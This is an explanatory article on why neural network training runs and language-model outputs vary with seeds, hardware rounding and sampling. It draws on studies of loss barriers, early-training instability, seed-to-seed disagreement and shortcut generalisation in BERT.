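# How sensitive neural networks are to random seeds, prompt wording and sampling

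## What can differ between two runs, and what counts as sensitivity?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training improves them step by step using example data. A language model is a neural network that scores every possible next piece of a text. It writes by repeatedly using these scores to choose a piece and add it to the text. Training and writing both involve random choices, and each step starts from the result of the previous one, so a small early difference has many chances to grow. Two training runs with the same code and data can produce networks that disagree about particular cases, and a single trained model can give two different answers to the same question. This matters to anyone who compares models or leaves a system to work through hundreds of steps unattended.

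### Training and generation, step by step

A training run begins with a random draw of the initial weights, often from a bell curve centred on zero. The program shuffles the training data and cuts it into small groups of examples, or minibatches. It runs the first minibatch through the network and computes the loss, a number that is high when the outputs are wrong. Next it computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Then comes the next minibatch, and so on for thousands or millions of steps:

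θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the weights at step t, Bₜ for the minibatch, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

Computers generate random numbers with a formula, and the random seed is the number that starts it. The same seed gives the same sequence of numbers. In training, the seed mainly determines the initial weights and the order of the data. A run is one complete execution, either of training or of a trained model on some task, and it helps to specify which each time.

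A trained language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Dividing the logits z by a number T, the temperature, and exponentiating turns them into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(z_y / T) / Σₖ exp(z_k / T)

The program draws one token with these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. If one token's logit is 2 above another's, the first token is about 7 times as likely at temperature 1 and about 55 times as likely at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is why greedy decoding (always taking the highest-scoring token) is also called temperature zero. An agent is a language model that uses tools in repeated steps, issuing a command, reading the result and then continuing.

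Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes both training and generation as a rule that takes the current state and returns the next one. The state is the list of weights in training and the text so far in generation, where the weights stay fixed. The full sequence of states is the trajectory, which for an agent includes all its text, tool calls and tool results. If two generation runs of the same model first differ at token 40, each token from 41 onward is computed from different text in the two runs.

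### Where small differences enter

The seed controls the two most obvious sources of randomness in training, the initial weights and the order of the data. Image training often adds a third, data augmentation, in which the program randomly alters each example to effectively enlarge the dataset.

Hardware arithmetic is a less obvious source of differences between runs. A computer rounds each number to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split large sums among many small units, and different processors split them differently, as *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*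 (2024) explains. Variable delays in fetching data from memory can also reorder the operations.

A single nondeterministic operation changes the output very little. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports a difference of 0.003% in one test. It also notes that setting a seed does not control this source of variation. In the software library it tested, the only way to remove the variation is to switch off the nondeterministic operations, which slows training by roughly 15%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that repeated training on an ordinary processor gave identical predictions once the algorithm's own randomness was removed, but that some disagreement remained on specialised chips. It calls the hardware part unavoidable, which seems too strong, since at least one library allows it to be switched off.

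Runs of a trained model can differ because the user words or lays out the prompt differently, or because the sampler draws a different token. Rounding can change the output here too, even at temperature zero, where no random draw should be left. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial language-model services still give varying output at that setting. Researchers also make small deliberate changes to weights, input or computation, called perturbations, to see how far the effects spread.

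### Three levels of difference

A claim that a model is sensitive is incomplete unless it specifies what the model is sensitive to and in which respect. Two runs can differ in their exact output, in their average score over many questions, or in how they behave on inputs of a kind the training data did not cover (out-of-distribution generalisation). Sensitivity in one of these respects does not imply sensitivity in another.

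Two runs can disagree on many individual questions and still get similar scores. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting each of 500 test questions right, independently each time, and takes the test twice. One run will be right and the other wrong on about 42% of the questions (2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42), but the two scores will typically be within about 3 percentage points of each other. With 50,000 questions, the runs still disagree on about 42% of them, but the typical gap in score falls to about 0.3 points.

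Now suppose instead that the model always gets 350 of the 500 questions right and always fails the other 150. Its average is again 70%, and no two runs ever disagree. So the average score, taken alone, carries no information about how repeatable the single answers are. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two cases with a standard identity:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

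Data variance comes from some questions being harder than others, and prediction variance comes from the same model answering the same question differently. In both invented cases the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 per question, but it is all prediction variance in the first and all data variance in the second. Real tests fall in between. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models, each pair answering the same questions, and found that prediction variance is typically the larger part of the uncertainty. Averaging over repeated runs removes prediction variance but not the variance that comes from which questions the test contains.

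Neither quantity measures how two runs differ on unfamiliar inputs. Two image classifiers might both recognise cows in photographs of pastures, one from the shape of the animal and the other mostly from the grass. On pasture photographs they may get the same score and even give the same answers, but the second would probably fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A test made of the same sort of data as the training set cannot reveal this difference, however many questions it has.

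Repeatability under one kind of change is no evidence of stability under another. With greedy decoding on carefully controlled hardware, a model will produce exactly the same text every time it gets the same prompt, but rewording all the prompts may still change its average score. Wang makes a related point, calling fixing the seed "brittle" because it only works for the exact same model.

### Three ways a difference can develop

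How quickly a small difference between two runs grows or shrinks depends on the process. Two runs of a step-by-step process might start one part in 100 million apart, which is somewhat less than a rounding error in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. If every step doubles the difference, it becomes as large as the quantities themselves in about 27 steps, since 2²⁷ is roughly 134 million. If each step instead adds a new, independent error of one part in 100 million, the errors partly cancel and their typical sum grows as the square root of the number of steps. If each step halves the difference, it shrinks toward zero.

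| Step | Difference doubles | Independent errors add up | Difference halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 20 | 0.01 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 27 | 1.3 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The independent errors would need 10¹⁶ steps to reach size one.

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, puts a number on this. It is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate or approach:

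|δ(t)| ≈ |δ(0)| e^(λt)

If the error doubles at every step, the exponent λ is ln 2, about 0.69, and if it halves, λ is about −0.69. *Predictability*, a review of the physics by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, uses the exponent to give a prediction horizon of (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀), where δ₀ is the initial error and Δ is the largest acceptable error. The horizon grows only logarithmically as the initial error shrinks. When the error doubles at every step, making the initial error a hundred times smaller extends the horizon by fewer than seven steps.

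Strictly, a Lyapunov exponent describes infinitely small differences followed for an infinitely long time. Boffetta and colleagues develop separate tools for errors of finite size. A language model has between 6 and about 100 layers and its answers have finite length, so Farid uses exponents measured over a finite number of steps, to which some of the classical theorems do not apply.

### Chaos stays within limits

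In mathematics, chaos means bounded, non-repeating behaviour of a deterministic system with a positive Lyapunov exponent, which is narrower than the everyday sense of something out of control. The requirement that the behaviour be bounded rules out some systems whose neighbouring values separate exponentially. For example, a rule that multiplies a number by 1.1 at each step drives neighbouring values apart exponentially and never repeats itself, but the numbers grow without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008, revised 2024) uses this rule as an example of behaviour that is not chaotic.

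A standard chaotic example is the logistic map, here in one of its versions:

xₜ₊₁ = 4xₜ(1 − xₜ)

Suppose the map starts at 0.2 in one run and at 0.20000001 in another. Over the first seven steps, the gap between the two runs grows about a hundredfold. The growth is uneven, and the gap shrinks by a third on the sixth step, but the long-run average is a doubling per step. After about thirty steps, the two sequences are no longer visibly related. Both still stay between 0 and 1, and for almost any starting value the long-run average of x is one half. The map can be sensitive to its starting value and still bounded because it stretches small gaps and folds the results back into the same interval.

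The logistic map also shows that determinism is different from predictability. A system is deterministic if its present state allows only one future. The map is deterministic and its rule fits on one line, yet someone who knows the starting value to eight digits still can't forecast the fortieth term. Each toss of a coin is random for practical purposes, but the number of heads in a thousand tosses will fall between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time. A training run with everything fixed, down to the order of the additions, will repeat exactly, but we still can't foresee its result without running it, or infer from its repeatability what a slightly different run would have done.

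Bounded noise is variation between runs that stays within stable limits, so averages over many runs settle. One way to get it is to combine two of the processes in the table, so that each step halves the existing difference and adds a new random error. Old errors fade as new ones arrive, and the typical difference levels off at about 1.15 times the size of a single error, whether the process runs for a hundred steps or a million. Without the halving, the spread keeps growing, though slowly.

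A chaotic system can therefore produce what looks like bounded noise to an outside observer, because the difference between two runs stops growing once it reaches the size of the available range. Weather forecasters handle this by starting a model from many slightly different initial conditions and reporting that rain falls in, say, 30% of the runs. That figure is useful even though no single run can be trusted weeks ahead.

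A system can also be very sensitive without being chaotic. If a marble sits on a ridge between two valleys, a breath of air can decide which valley it rolls into. Once it has settled, a small push won't move it to the other valley. The marble's path is highly sensitive only at the start, and after that, small differences between marbles in the same valley shrink. Someone who measured only the final distance between two marbles might well conclude that the system was chaotic.

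### What to measure

Using data to tell these cases apart is harder than defining them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematicians and scientists have no agreed definition of chaos, and every definition it discusses has counterexamples. It also warns against inferring chaos from some exponential growth in a noisy dataset, since an exponential can be fitted to any growth.

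With a random process, one can compare two runs that share the same random draws and differ only by a small perturbation, or two runs with different draws. Boffetta and colleagues treat both comparisons as legitimate and point out that the results can be very different. For a neural network, keeping the same minibatches in the same order and changing the weights slightly isolates how strongly the training process itself amplifies a difference. Changing the seed measures the full spread a practitioner will see. A large spread between seeds is not by itself evidence of amplification, because the runs received different inputs throughout.

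Text generation also involves choosing discrete tokens. Under greedy decoding, a rounding error in the logits has no effect on the text if it is smaller than the top-two margin, the gap between the two highest logits. When the margin is tiny, the same error can change the token, and the model then generates every later token from a different text. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) reports this pattern in a small open model with 1.5 billion weights, where the difference stayed hidden for a while and then jumped. Whether this counts as chaos is a separate question, and a smooth exponential describes it only roughly at best.

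For training runs, generated answers and agents, the main questions are how differences grow, how large they are when growth stops, and whether the distribution over many runs is stable. We can infer little about the other two from fast growth. The logistic map's state becomes unrelated to its starting point within about thirty steps, yet its average is steady. Independent errors that accumulate slowly look harmless for a long time, but their total has no limit.

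## Why do training runs that start almost identically end in different networks?

Training can amplify a difference that is far too small to matter in any single step. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier twice with every source of randomness fixed. Before the second run, they changed one weight by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch (one pass through the training data), 2.33 points after two and 10.42 after three. The gap later closed, and both networks finished at about 90% accuracy.

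Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks that each began with a one-bit change to a randomly chosen weight. Pairs of finished networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, nearly the same as the 10.7% they found when they let every source of randomness vary. To explain this, we need to know when in training the runs separate, and whether the training process or fresh noise drives them apart.

### Copying a network partway through training

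Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured when runs separate. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end, each with its own data order and augmentation. If the copies end up in the same low-loss region, the randomness after step k did not affect which region training reached. For ResNet-20, a 20-layer network trained to sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, this was the case from step 2,000 onward, or 3% of the way through training. For the larger ResNet-50, trained on the much bigger ImageNet dataset, it was the case from 20% onward. Because copies made later also have less time to drift apart, Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with a full-length training run after each copy, and the results were the same.

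Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, created several child networks from one parent at a chosen training step. They found that a linear approximation describes training well after an early chaotic phase.

In both experiments the copies receive different noise after the split, so the final difference reflects both amplification and fresh noise. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, separated the two by disturbing one copy a single time:

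1. Choose the starting weights θ₀, either random or from a network that someone has already trained.
2. Train for t steps to reach θₜ.
3. Copy the network and perturb one copy, so that θ′ₜ = θₜ + σε. Here ε gives the direction of the perturbation and σ its size relative to the initial weights.
4. Train both copies to the final step T with the same minibatches, the same augmentation and deterministic arithmetic.
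5. Measure how much θ_T and θ′_T differ.

Without a perturbation, the two final networks are identical, so any difference in step 5 comes from the perturbation. At a σ of 0.01, the perturbation is about 1% as large as the initial weights. Kwok and colleagues set its direction using either the gradient from one extra minibatch, which imitates an extra training step, or random Gaussian noise.

### What a loss barrier measures

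The plain distance between two sets of weights is hard to interpret, because networks with quite different weights can compute nearly the same function. Kwok and colleagues therefore also measured the loss barrier. They took the straight line between the two final networks, computed the loss at 11 evenly spaced points along it, and looked for the largest rise above the straight-line average of the two ends:

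B = max over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 of [ ℓ(αθ_T + (1 − α)θ′_T) − αℓ(θ_T) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′_T) ]

Here ℓ is the training loss, and α = 0.5 gives the network whose every weight lies halfway between those of the two copies.

A network with a single weight w illustrates the formula. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025) uses the toy loss V(w) = w⁴/4 − w²/2, which has valleys at w = −1 and w = 1 and a ridge at 0. If one run ends at −1 and another at 1, both have a loss of −0.25, but the loss halfway between them is 0, so the barrier is 0.25. If the runs end at 0.9 and 1.1, the loss dips between them and the barrier is zero.

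If the barrier is above zero, no single bowl-shaped (convex) valley contains both networks. Researchers usually read a zero barrier as a sign that the networks share a valley, or basin, but this needs an extra assumption because the test covers only one straight line between them. Networks separated by a barrier may still be connected by a curved path. Frankle and colleagues cite earlier work that found such paths, with roughly constant loss, between image networks trained from different random weights.

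Barriers matter when merging models by averaging their weights. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* with two language models they had trained separately from scratch. The merged model averaged about 35% on three multiple-choice tests where guessing would give about 33%. Single models scored between 56% and 59%.

### The first 0.5% of training

Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps and found that perturbing the initial weights by only 0.01% of their size produced a large barrier between the trained networks. Changing a single weight, out of about a million, was still enough. A change that small is well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware, so we should expect two runs with the same seed on nondeterministic processors to reach different basins.

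The effect fades very quickly. When Kwok and colleagues applied the same perturbations at step 125, 0.5% of the way through training, the barriers were much smaller. The learning rate was still in its warm-up at that point, rising gradually to its full value. From the halfway point onward, only perturbations about 10% as large as the initial weights left any barrier.

At the very start of training, the direction of the perturbation hardly matters. Both the minibatch gradient and random noise lead to high barriers, which suggests that the instability comes from where the network is in weight space. Later in training, random noise leads to lower barriers than a gradient of the same size, so the direction does matter by then.

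Summers and Dinneen trained networks for 500 epochs and switched the randomness on only after epoch 50. The final accuracies still varied almost as much as when it was on throughout, which seems to contradict the idea of a decisive early phase. The two findings may be compatible, since networks in the same basin can disagree about individual images. The first steps could determine the basin, and later noise could determine where in the basin a run stops. If so, the choice of basin adds little to the variation in accuracy. Nobody has tested this directly on Summers and Dinneen's networks, which would require measuring the barriers between them.

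### Reordered neurons

A barrier can also arise merely because two networks order their neurons differently. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged. Suppose the first neuron in one network detects vertical edges and the second detects horizontal ones, while another network has them the other way round. The two networks are equivalent, but averaging their weights gives two neurons that each respond to a mix of both kinds of edge, so the loss on the straight line between the networks could be very high.

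Kwok and colleagues tested whether differences in neuron order caused the barriers, using an algorithm that reorders one copy's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. The barriers did not fall. The algorithm may miss the best reordering, so the test can't rule out this cause completely. But the same algorithm somewhat lowers barriers between networks that started from different random weights, so its failure on copies of one network is fairly good evidence that the copies differ in more than neuron order.

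A second comparison supports this. Kwok and colleagues gave both networks the same images and compared the outputs of their last internal block, using a similarity measure that ignores the order of neurons. Earlier and larger perturbations made the outputs less similar.

### Why the early steps amplify differences

For two runs with the same minibatches, one training step changes a very small difference δ between their weights approximately as follows:

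δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηH) δₜ

Here, I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss surface curves. In a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh. The difference shrinks if h is between 0 and 2/η. It grows if h is negative, as it is across a ridge. It also grows if h is above 2/η, because each step then overshoots the valley floor and lands farther up the opposite side.

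The toy loss shows how the timing of a perturbation can matter. With a learning rate of 0.1, two runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 are on opposite sides of the ridge. Their separation grows by about 10% per step, and after roughly 70 steps they are near opposite valleys. Once two runs are in the same valley, the gap between them shrinks by about a fifth at every step. A perturbation of 0.002 can therefore change which valley a run ends in if it comes at the start, but it has no lasting effect later. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed for real networks, which have many directions, because Kwok and colleagues do not identify the ones responsible for the early divergence.

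It does help explain what reduces the instability. Extending warm-up from 2% to 20% of training lowered the barriers. A smaller learning rate raises the limit 2/η, so fewer directions overshoot. Near a ridge, a smaller rate slows the growth per step but can't reverse it, which may be why longer warm-up doesn't eliminate the instability. The overshoot limit is also only approximate. Farid trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and found several directions with curvature 5% to 14% above 2/η. He concludes that exceeding the limit in some direction does not by itself mean that training will blow up.

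A wider network was also more stable. Kwok and colleagues suspect this is because very wide networks behave during training almost like linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs. Summers and Dinneen found that with linear models, a one-bit change left the whole run extremely close to the original and changed no test predictions. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back. A network of finite width only approximates the linear case, so some instability should remain.

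The experiment can't isolate the effect of width, though, because the wide network also had 8 layers instead of 20. Combining this network with the longer warm-up worked better than either change alone, but a perturbation at the start still produced a barrier. The effects of batch size and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) are unclear, because the main text and appendix of *The Butterfly Effect* describe opposite effects for both.

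### Does the difference grow exponentially?

Kwok and colleagues tracked the weight distance and the barrier through training and found that neither grew exponentially. The difference would grow exponentially, with a steady Lyapunov exponent, if the multiplier stayed about the same from step to step. A perturbation a thousand times smaller would then produce a difference a thousand times smaller until the growth levelled off, but the curves for perturbations of different sizes were nearly indistinguishable.

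Their fine-tuning measurements illustrate how little the size of the initial perturbation can matter. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a new task. They took a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, a version of the image dataset with 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Near the start of fine-tuning, a perturbation of 0.001% led to a final weight distance of 39.4, and one of 1% led to 40.4. The barrier was zero to two decimal places in both cases. So two runs can end up considerably far apart, at a distance that hardly depends on the size of the perturbation, and still finish in the same basin.

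Jiménez-González and colleagues did find exponential growth under different conditions. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons to recognise handwritten digits, computing each gradient from the whole training set to avoid minibatch noise. At an extremely large learning rate of 10, they perturbed every weight by at most 10⁻⁸. The distance between the perturbed and original networks grew exponentially for about 30 steps before levelling off. Averaged over 50 random starting points, the exponent was about 0.68 per step, which means the distance nearly doubled at each step. Over 30 steps, this growth multiplies a difference by roughly 700 million, enough to bring 10⁻⁸ up to the scale of the weights.

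None of the starting points showed this growth at small learning rates, but nearly all did once the learning rate reached about 7.5. Training also reached 90% accuracy in the fewest steps around that rate. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports the same relationship, but it draws on its authors' earlier calculation, so it is not an independent confirmation.

Training on the toy loss also becomes chaotic if the steps are large enough. Above a learning rate of 1, the weight can no longer settle at the bottom of either valley. At 2, it wanders indefinitely between about −1.41 and 1.41, and small gaps between runs triple per step on average. In the digit network, by contrast, the gaps grow exponentially only temporarily at the learning rates where it learns well, which is why Jiménez-González and colleagues call this phase a chaotic transient.

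The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Kwok and colleagues used minibatches, warm-up and a peak learning rate of 0.1, although learning rates are hard to compare between such different networks. A brief burst of exponential separation in the first few steps could also be hard to see in curves that cover a whole training run. Farid also points out that the data and the learning rate change during ordinary training, so the rule that takes one state to the next keeps changing. The classical theory mostly concerns fixed rules. The evidence shows that ordinary training is very sensitive at the start, but it doesn't show the sustained exponential separation that chaos requires.

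### Networks that have already been trained

In Kwok and colleagues' small image networks, fine-tuning was generally more stable when the network had already been trained for longer. A fully pre-trained ResNet-50 was much harder to push into another basin than one with very little pre-training or one with random weights.

Language models did not follow the pattern consistently. Kwok and colleagues used MultiBERT, a collection of repeated training runs of BERT, an older language model for classifying text, with copies saved at many points in each run. They fine-tuned copies from steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000. The most heavily trained copy had the largest barriers on two tasks, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers suggest that the model may have fitted its original training data too closely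 and become brittle, but they did not test this.

They found a similar trend when they fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems. The copies had already seen 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and those trained for longer again tended to have higher barriers. An image model with extra training on a second dataset had barriers about ten times as high as those of a model of the same size without it.

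Models could perform well despite high barriers. On the question-and-sentence task, the most heavily trained MultiBERT copy reached 91% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 84% for the least trained. Kwok and colleagues averaged only two runs for each fine-tuning setting, and OLMo-1B is tiny by 2026 standards, so it is unclear whether longer training also makes the largest models less stable.

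### Initialisation against data order

It is natural to ask whether the initial weights or the order of the data matters more. Kim and colleagues varied them separately in language models with 300 million weights, using five training runs for each condition. They measured how much the final loss on unseen text varied between runs:

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
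| Initial weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

If the two sources had independent, additive effects, their variances would add, and varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105 (the square root of 0.0076² + 0.0072²). The measured figure is lower, but with only five runs, each estimate is uncertain by about a third, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the effects add or which source is larger.

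Summers and Dinneen trained image classifiers 100 times under each condition. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for hardware nondeterminism. If these effects were independent and additive, varying everything at once would give about 0.47, but the measured value was 0.26. Changing a single weight by one bit, with nothing else varied, gave 0.21.

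The effects of the sources don't add up because each source alone can cause nearly all of the divergence. Once training has amplified one difference as far as it can, a second disturbance changes which outcome the run reaches but barely widens the range of possible outcomes. For the same reason, fixing only some of the sources reduces the variation very little. When Summers and Dinneen held the initial weights constant and let the other three sources vary, they still measured a standard deviation of 0.22.

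## How much does the training seed change what a model can do and how it generalises?

Networks trained with different seeds end up with different weights, but they usually perform equally well on ordinary test data. The seed matters much more on inputs unlike the training data. It also matters for skills that a model of a given size can only just learn, where one run may succeed almost completely and another fail almost completely.

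### Fifty language models from one recipe

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 language models for *PolyPythias* and added them to five existing ones from Pythia, a family of open models. The 50 runs cover five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. Every run took 143,000 training steps on the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens of English text. The seed determined the initial weights and how the program shuffled documents and packed them into batches.

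Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests across seeds, and improved at about the same time in training. To find exceptions, they took four tests on which every size beat guessing and looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They found only two among the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size. In both, the training loss spiked and accuracy suddenly dropped.

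The researchers used statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance, to trace the trouble. They fitted a statistical model that assigns each saved copy of a network to one of five states. The stable runs went through the states in order. The two outliers entered the third state too early, skipped the state that normally follows and later returned to the first. They departed from the usual order long before their accuracy suffered, but this was not a practical early warning, because reliably predicting a run's final performance took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

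Training was unstable for two of the ten largest models and none of the 40 smaller ones, which is too few cases to tell whether instability increases with size. Van der Wal and colleagues mention an earlier set of ten training runs of a model with 7 billion weights, but nobody has released the copies saved during training.

The models' answers to individual questions were less consistent than their scores. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

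κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two of the easier science tests, kappa was about 0.5 for most of training. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, they agree by chance on 25% of the questions, so a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 62% of them.

### Lucky seeds and finite tests

Even the small differences in score between runs are partly an effect of the test set. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, for 64 epochs each time, with the same setup but different seeds. The networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

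Jordan found that picking the best of many runs with different seeds brings almost no improvement on other test images. After splitting the test images into two halves, Jordan compared how the runs scored on each. The quarter of the runs with the highest scores on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, and the best run on one half was no better than average on the other.

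The explanation is that the errors are almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one particular image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two errors are independent, 22.0% of the networks should get both right, and the measured figure was 21.8%. A test score then behaves like the average of many biased coin flips, with variance

(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where n is the number of images and εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong. This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Only the small excess reflects real differences between the networks. By subtracting the predicted variance from the measured one, Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of just 0.033 points.

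An earlier title of Jordan's paper, listed in the references of *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023), described the variance as "harmless and inevitable". Harmless here means that another seed would not give the user a better classifier for new images of the same kind, although it can still change the answer for any particular image.

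"Inevitable" refers to a property called class-wise calibration. Suppose we collect all the images that 30% to 40% of the trained networks call a cat. If the networks are calibrated as a group, 30% to 40% of those images really are cats. Jordan proves that for tasks with two classes, calibration and nearly equal true accuracy together imply a variance in test error of about

error rate / 2n

For an error rate of 6% and 10,000 test images, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points. Its predictions closely matched the measured variation on 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made by grouping the CIFAR-10 classes in different ways.

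Jordan also found cases where the seed made a real difference. After only four epochs, nearly all the variation between runs was genuine, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points. Jordan then fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The true standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, whose fine-tuning was unstable. Keeping the best of several runs makes sense for the larger model but would be nearly useless for the smaller one.

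The true variation was also larger on unfamiliar test data, for reasons Jordan could not explain. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but a typical pair gave different labels to 16% of the test images.

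Suppose models A and B both classify 759 out of 1,000 images correctly and disagree on 160. If one of the two is right whenever they disagree, the results look like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 679 | 80 |
| A wrong | 80 | 161 |

Replacing A with B would correct up to 80 errors and introduce the same number of new ones, so accuracy would not change. The number is probably below 80, because the models sometimes disagree by giving two different wrong answers. D'Amour and colleagues do not report how often this happens. Users who had learned which images A gets wrong would have to relearn this for B.

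The disagreement was smaller in a larger image model that had first been trained on a separate collection of 300 million images. Thirty copies averaged 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet, and pairs disagreed on 6.4% of the images. For both models, pairs disagreed far more often on ObjectNet, a test set that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. Pairs of the larger model disagreed on 25% of those images, and pairs of ResNet-50s on 51%.

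### One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

A test of a single rule can reveal much larger differences between seeds. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs all started from the same pre-trained model and differed only in the initial weights of a small added classifier and the order of the training examples.

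On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average, and on 72% of the examples the 100 copies were either all right or all wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test set that exposes shortcuts. One possible shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another whenever it uses the same words. It usually works, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On sentences where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, the copies varied enormously:

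| Construction | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

Most copies scored below the 50% that guessing would give, as we would expect of models that rely on the shortcut. With passives, such as "The student was stopped by the doctor", nearly all of them followed the shortcut every time. The seed mattered for the other constructions, where some copies had partly learned to use the grammar.

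Errors on these sentences clearly aren't independent. If they were, a set of only 100 sentences with subject and object swapped would give a standard deviation of at most 4 points, not 17. The same word-order rule applies to the whole set, so a copy that has learned something about word order does better on many sentences at once, and averaging over more of them does not cancel the difference. Ordinary test data is difficult in many unrelated ways, so the gains and losses mostly balance out. This may partly answer Jordan's question about unfamiliar data, but nobody has shown that it explains the results on sketches.

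Later results suggest that other training details matter as well as the seed. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) describes fine-tuning BERT models of several sizes repeatedly with two sets of training code. The same 110-million-weight model that McCoy and colleagues used averaged 69% on HANS overall with one set of code and 54% with the other, although its ordinary test scores were almost identical (84.0% and 83.7%). The standard deviations between seeds were 4 points and 0.8 points. The smallest model, with 4.4 million weights, scored 50% and hardly varied, presumably because it learned nothing beyond the shortcut. The largest, with 340 million weights, averaged 78% and 72%, and its scores still varied by about 2 points between seeds.

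### Why the training data can leave several rules equally good

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which I is the number of infected people, S the number still susceptible and N the whole population:

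dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

β is the rate of transmission and D is the average length of an infection. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. From early case numbers we can estimate β − 1/D, but not β and D separately.

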